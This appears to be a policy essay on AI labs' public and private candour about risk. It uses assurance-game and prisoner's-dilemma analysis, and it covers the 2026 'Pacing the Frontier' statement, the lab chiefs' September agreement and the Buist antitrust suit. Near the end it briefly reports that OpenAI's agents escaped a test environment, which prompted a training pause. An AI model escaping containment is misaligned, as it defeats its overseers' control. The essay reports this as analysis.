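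Staff turnover adds to the number of people who know, because those who leave don't forget what they heard. Suppose 100 people know the leaders' real view, and each year 20 of them leave and 20 newcomers learn it. After five years 200 people know, and the yearly chance of exposure has risen from about 10% to 18%. Former staff may also be more willing to talk, particularly if they joined a competitor, although their remaining equity can discourage them. OpenAI's old exit agreements must have lowered the chance considerably until the company dropped them in 2024.

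A lawsuit can reveal a gap between what a lab says in public and in private, even if no employee leaks anything. Musk's case against OpenAI made Greg Brockman's private notes public about eight years after he wrote them. Labs now face suits from authors, customers and state governments, and any of these could lead to a court order for internal messages. People at labs also write a lot down, so a search through old messages may find a careless sentence that jurors or reporters will remember.

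These estimates treat each insider as acting independently. In practice, employees watch each other, as they did in September 2026, when several spoke up within hours of Coxon. A year in which nobody speaks up is therefore more likely than calculated, but when one person does, the lab may have to answer ten at once.

The effect of such an exposure on public opinion depends on whether the lab had been understating or overstating its fears. If its messages showed that leaders were more frightened than they had sounded, the mad cow case suggests that people would trust the lab less and worry more about AI. If the messages showed leaders laughing at their own warnings, the effect would probably be closer to that of the climate emails. People would worry less, and university researchers who had sincerely issued the same warnings would lose credibility along with the lab.

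A randomized experiment could test this directly. Everyone would read a lab's public statement about risk. One group would also read a private message that matched the statement, another would read one that expressed more fear, and a third would read one that dismissed the risk. Researchers would then ask everyone how much they trusted that lab, its competitors and independent scientists, and how dangerous they thought AI was. They should ask again a few months later, since most Americans who remembered the climate emails had forgotten what was in them within a year.

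## Does private or public talk help rival labs slow down together?

A lab that is frank about the danger may still race, because slowing down alone could give a competitor the lead. Its rivals therefore also pay attention to what it says about risk, because they want to know whether it would slow down if they did.

### Why assurance matters

Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows invented payoffs for one lab, and the other faces the same choice.

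| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows | 3 | −3 |
| This lab races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the other lab slows, slowing is worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Slowing is better only if *p* is above 80%. Both labs would be best off slowing together, but a lab that is 75% sure its rival will slow still does better on average by racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

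If the payoff for racing while the other lab slows down rises from 2 to 4, racing is worth 3*p* + 1, which is more than the 6*p* − 3 from slowing down, whatever *p* is. Even a lab that was certain its rival would slow down would race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and talk alone can't solve it, because a promise to slow down doesn't change what a lab would gain by breaking it.

Assurance is harder with more labs. Suppose there are four, and slowing works only if all of them do it. For there to be an 80% chance that the other three all slow, each must slow with a probability of about 93%, assuming their probabilities are equal and independent (0.93³ ≈ 0.8).

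Talk can fail even in the assurance game. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player who doesn't plan to cooperate may still want the other player to. A lab that plans to race gets 2 if its rival slows down and only 1 if the rival races, so it has a reason to promise that it will slow down. The rival therefore learns very little from the promise.

People in experiments coordinate better than this argument suggests. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) had students play an assurance game for money. Without communication, pairs almost never reached the best outcome. They reached it about half the time when one player could announce a plan, and about nine times in ten when both could. But in that game, a player who chose the safe option earned the same whatever the other did, so nobody gained by lying. Gary Charness (2000) used payoffs that did reward lying and found that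 announcements still helped a lot. Students playing for a few dollars have less reason to deceive each other than AI labs do, but the experiments suggest that an exchange of statements helps more than an appeal from one lab.

### Which game are the labs in?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Continuations, an investor's blog, similarly argued that a lab would lose its position if it slowed down alone, but that all labs would be better off if they slowed down together. According to the blog, companies are years away from making full use of current models, so racing brings diminishing returns while the cost of computing keeps growing.

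Both descriptions fit either game, because in each one slowing alone is the worst outcome and slowing together is better than racing together. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were sure that every other lab had slowed down.

In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", as Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. A lab in an assurance game would say this, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma might too, since the pledge requires nothing of it until every rival has verifiably stopped.

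A lab's beliefs about the danger help determine which game it is in. Suppose its leaders value having the market to themselves at 4 and slowing down with everyone else at 3, but think that racing alone carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would lower their payoff by 20. That risk reduces the expected payoff from racing alone to 2, so they would rather slow down with the others. If they privately put the chance at 2%, racing alone is still worth 3.6, and they would break any agreement. With these figures, the game changes when the leaders put the chance of disaster at 5%.

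Rivals therefore need to know what a lab's leaders really think about the risk, as well as what they plan to do. Leaders who exaggerate their fear in public will seem more willing to slow down than they are. If they sound calmer than they feel, their rivals could give up on an agreement that would have worked.

The payoff from racing while rivals slow down also depends on how long a lead lasts. A lab would gain little by cheating if competitors could catch up within months, but it might gain almost everything if AI that builds better AI made a small lead permanent. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this kind of self-improvement had begun across the industry. That may be pushing the labs towards the prisoner's dilemma just as their leaders are becoming more worried.

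The labs' past behavior doesn't settle the question. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause, and no lab paused. Felstead argues that none could be confident the others would follow, but labs in a prisoner's dilemma would also have ignored the letter. The labs' positions may also differ. If one lab would race whatever happened, the rest can't be confident enough to slow down, even if they would all prefer to.

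### What a public statement adds

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public events help people solve such problems by creating common knowledge. He noticed that companies selling products that are more useful when many people buy them, such as a new kind of computer, paid more per viewer to advertise on very popular programs. People who see an advertisement during the Super Bowl, America's most watched broadcast, know that millions of others are watching it too.

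If a lab's chief sent separate private messages to three rivals, each would be unsure what the others had heard. The chief could remove that doubt by meeting with all three together. A public commitment to slow down would also inform the lab's staff, let investors adjust their expectations, and let officials ask later whether the lab had kept its promise.

Publicity can also show people how many others agree with them. In his 1991 article "Now Out of Never", the economist Timur Kuran explained how preference falsification could keep an unpopular government in place and then let it collapse within weeks. He imagined ten people who dislike their government. One will protest whatever happens, and one never will. The other eight will join once 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% of the group, respectively, are protesting. With only one protester, or 10%, nobody else joins. But if one of the two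 people who needed 20% comes to need only 10%, she joins. That raises the total to 20%, which is enough for the next person to join, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

An observer would have seen no difference between the two groups beforehand. Kuran thought this was why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. When pollsters asked East Germans a few months later whether they had expected a revolution, only 5% said yes.

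### The July statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI could create a much better future but that this was not guaranteed, and that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. They argued that society might therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

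The request was fairly modest. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. Employees could sign whether they thought the labs should stop that week or hoped nobody would ever use the tools, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many wanted a slowdown.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day. It had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, or nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Those 267 people presumably had some reason to hide their names from employers, colleagues or the public, even though the statement was mild and senior executives had signed it. This is some evidence of the pressure Kuran described, although a few may simply have disliked publicity. Anonymous signing was a useful compromise, because it made the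 size of the group public without exposing every member.

Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures a day later, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own lab. The list had grown by only 17% in five days. Under Kuran's model, the list would start small and grow quickly once people saw others sign. More than a thousand names on the first day suggests that the organisers had collected most of them privately, so that nobody had to go first in public.

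OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement almost immediately, which removed much of the risk for staff who had signed it. A week later, in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) joined its supporters in Congress and called for mandatory rules. The statement also showed each lab that many employees at rival labs shared its concerns. A chief executive who wanted to slow down could now expect less resistance from his own staff and somewhat more cooperation from staff at rival labs.

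### The case for closed doors

Publicity makes it harder to bargain. In *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage modeled negotiations in which people can't be sure their representative is on their side. When they are watching, the representative has a reason to prove her loyalty by taking a tough position, even if a compromise would serve them better. Behind closed doors she gains nothing by posturing, but the people she represents find it harder to tell whether she bargained for them or for herself.

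A lab's chief executive has a similar problem. With investors listening, he may insist that his competitors slow down first. In private, he could admit that his next model is late anyway and offer to delay it by three months if they delay theirs. The public would have to trust that the labs were agreeing to delays for the sake of safety and not to divide up the market.

Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) shows that private threats between governments can work as well as public ones. A leader who makes a public threat risks embarrassment if he backs down, which makes the threat believable. It also makes giving in more embarrassing for the other side, so both may end up stuck. A private threat puts less pressure on the leader who makes it, but lets his opponent give way without humiliation.

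During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy secretly assured the Soviet Union that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, and the Soviet Union withdrew its own from Cuba. Secrecy probably made the deal easier for Kennedy to offer, but his officials then denied that there had been a trade. Private deals between labs could also end up misleading the public. For example, one lab might privately tell another that it will go to regulators unless the other delays a dangerous model. The second lab might then delay the model and blame a chip shortage. The public would be safer for a few months, but it would learn nothing about the danger and would be wrong about why the model was late.

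In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a more limited use for secrecy. They argue that governments often have evidence that another country is breaking an agreement but won't publish it, because doing so would reveal how they got it. An international body that can keep secrets helps solve this problem. In the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, became more willing to accept intelligence from its members and better at protecting it. In 1993 it used American satellite photographs to confront North Korea about hidden nuclear waste sites.

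Carnegie and Carson also warned in a 2018 article that exposing violations can backfire. A country that hears about a neighbor's secret weapons program may start one of its own. Similarly, a lab that publicly accused a rival of secretly speeding up might persuade other labs to race. The accusing lab would do better to show its evidence first to an evaluator who can check it.

These arguments support bargaining over terms and handling evidence in private, but not telling the public that the risk is lower than the negotiators believe. Doing that would also weaken the negotiators' position, since voters and investors who think the danger is small will see little reason to accept a slower pace.

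### The agreement of September 12

The labs' leaders had begun to call for restraint before Coxon resigned. Pachocki wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that he hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the industry had common safety standards.

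Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on Saturday, September 12. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they improved their models.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

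Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei wrote that the second step needed the whole industry, and that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would require government support.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that an hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

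By that evening each of the four knew what the others had said, and knew that the whole industry had seen it. Their general attitude was therefore close to common knowledge. In terms of the assurance game, they had agreed that they preferred the outcome worth 3, but none of them had said how much they would slow down, when they would start, or how they would measure it. A lab that cut its pace by 5% and a lab that cut it by half could both claim to have kept their word.

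The labs had also been in contact privately before the exchange. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that three days after it, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He may have meant anything from technical discussions about monitoring to talks about pace. Private contact may well have made the chiefs more confident of a friendly reply, in which case private and public talk both helped.

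One of two quick objections came from David Sacks, a former Trump administration official. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". But a lab in the assurance game would want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first, so refusing his dare would not prove that a lab was lying.

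The other objection was that Chinese projects would overtake democratic countries that slowed down. Amodei accepted that these countries could slow down only by as much as their lead. If that lead is nine months, the American labs can slow down by a combined total of nine months, and each month of delay makes the next more dangerous. Huamani and Chan (2026) listed profits and opposition from President Trump as further obstacles in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

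### What competition law forbids

On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. They want an injunction and triple damages, and hope to represent subscribers across the country. According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they say they were harmed because a subscription is worth less if the model behind it improves more slowly than it would have under competition.

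They rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead thinks a joint pause might fall into this group, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

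Even if a court did weigh benefits against harm, it might not count safety as a benefit. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since Congress had already decided that competition was good. A judge might treat AI differently because the people at risk include billions who never bought the product, but labs can't count on that.

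A lab that pauses by itself breaks no antitrust law, because section 1 requires an agreement. Competitors may also watch each other and behave alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit over similar behavior must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement.

Public statements are harder to classify, but a chief executive can't make an illegal offer safe by making it in public. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, told stock analysts on a conference call that his company would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, treated this as an invitation to collude and didn't need to show that the rival had accepted. Valassis settled in 2006 and promised not to do it again.

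The subscribers base their case on this idea. According to Stan, they describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cite no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman answered two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The subscribers present Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as proof that they went ahead anyway.

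They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if companies controlled safety through private deals. His clients accept that the labs may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, or for an exemption. This follows the Supreme Court's 1961 *Noerr* decision, which protects competitors who jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The signatories of the July statement were also protected, since they asked the government to act.

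Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The table combines his analysis with the cases above.

| What the labs do | Legal risk | How much assurance it gives rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each publishes its view of the danger | Very low | Some, if rivals believe it |
| One pauses alone | Very low | Some, because pausing costs money |
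| They jointly ask for a law | Very low | Little until the law passes |
| One publicly offers to slow if the others do | Uncertain | More, but the terms are vague |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate | A good deal |
| They sign an agreement to pause, with penalties | High | The most, if someone enforces it |
| They obey a law that requires pauses | Very low | The most |

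Apart from a law, the arrangements that give rivals the most assurance also carry the most legal risk. Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement.

The first row matters most for candor. A lab's chief executive can tell everyone that he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or that he thinks the industry is moving too fast, without offering his competitors anything. Lawyers who have read *Buist* may still advise him to say less about both. Antitrust law gives them good reason to object to "we will slow down if you do", but almost none to object to an honest estimate.

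### What government clearance would change

The kind of waiver Amodei asked for would give labs limited protection if it came only from the federal agencies. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still bring a case like *Buist*. Official guidance has the same limit, although judges might find it persuasive. Constantin reports that labs have nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe.

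Congress could do more. In 1984 it passed a partial antitrust exception for companies that do research together. If they register the project, courts must weigh its benefits, and anyone who wins an antitrust case against them gets actual damages rather than triple damages. The exception could protect labs that study alignment together, but it is a poor fit for a slowdown because it excludes most agreements that restrict the companies' other research.

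Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop when their models pass defined danger thresholds. A company that obeys a legal command is not conspiring with its competitors. Such a law would also change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of 2 for racing while the other lab slows would reduce the gain from 4 to 2, which turns the dilemma back into the assurance game. A fine above 4 on any lab that raced, whatever the other did, could make slowing the better choice even for a lab that distrusted its rival.

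Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an exemption a ruse. Four companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily go on to discuss prices, or how to keep out a fifth. Felstead also opposes a general exemption but wants a narrow one, with conditions that would stop the labs from using it as cover for collusion. Independent minutes and a government official in the room would be obvious conditions, and the labs could still negotiate out of public view.

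On October 3 the subscribers' case was still at the complaint stage, and no court had certified them as a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Before Felstead wrote in June, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work. In November Amodei was still asking for legislation. His proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

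### Did anyone slow down?

The clearest change in conduct came in October, when METR's staff arrived at Anthropic's offices. The White House accord of September 29 also encouraged outside evaluation across the industry. Evaluators could make a slowdown more likely by reducing the danger of slowing alone. If they caught a racing lab early enough to cut the other lab's loss from −3 to −1, slowing would be worth 4*p* − 1, and 67% confidence would be enough instead of 80%. But checking what a lab is doing doesn't by itself slow the lab down. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects, much as Gyges did, that evaluators have no government penalties behind them.

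OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face hack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and paused training again in late September after its agents escaped from another test environment. These pauses are evidence that a lab can stop for a while without its rivals, but they are poor evidence that the public agreement worked, because the first came before it and both followed accidents.

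Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This looks like a costly signal, but he gave the interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, and his finance chief had already told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, treats this as a reason to doubt that a company's moral concerns, even if genuine, can restrain its commercial ones.

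There is little sign that models improved more slowly. METR's best guess was that in October Anthropic was still making progress about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier. However, the estimate had a wide range, and the work behind that progress had begun well before September. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it was taking first steps towards the rules he proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the company was still racing to superintelligence and that this encouraged others to race too.

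Amodei also described a way to reward caution without an agreement. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. If so, a careful lab gets better staff, which offsets some of the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in, and so mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

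So far, the public statements have changed expectations more than conduct. The lawsuit gives the labs a reason to say so. Subscribers who want damages must show that they lost something, and a lab could answer that its models improved as fast as ever. That might be a good defence, but the lab would then have trouble telling the public that it had put safety ahead of speed.

Evaluators with access to several labs could find out which account is true. They could compare the computing power each lab planned, before September 12, to use for training with the amount it used afterwards. They could also compare how long labs held finished models for safety work before release. The most convincing sign would be a lab holding back a finished model while a competitor released an equally capable one.
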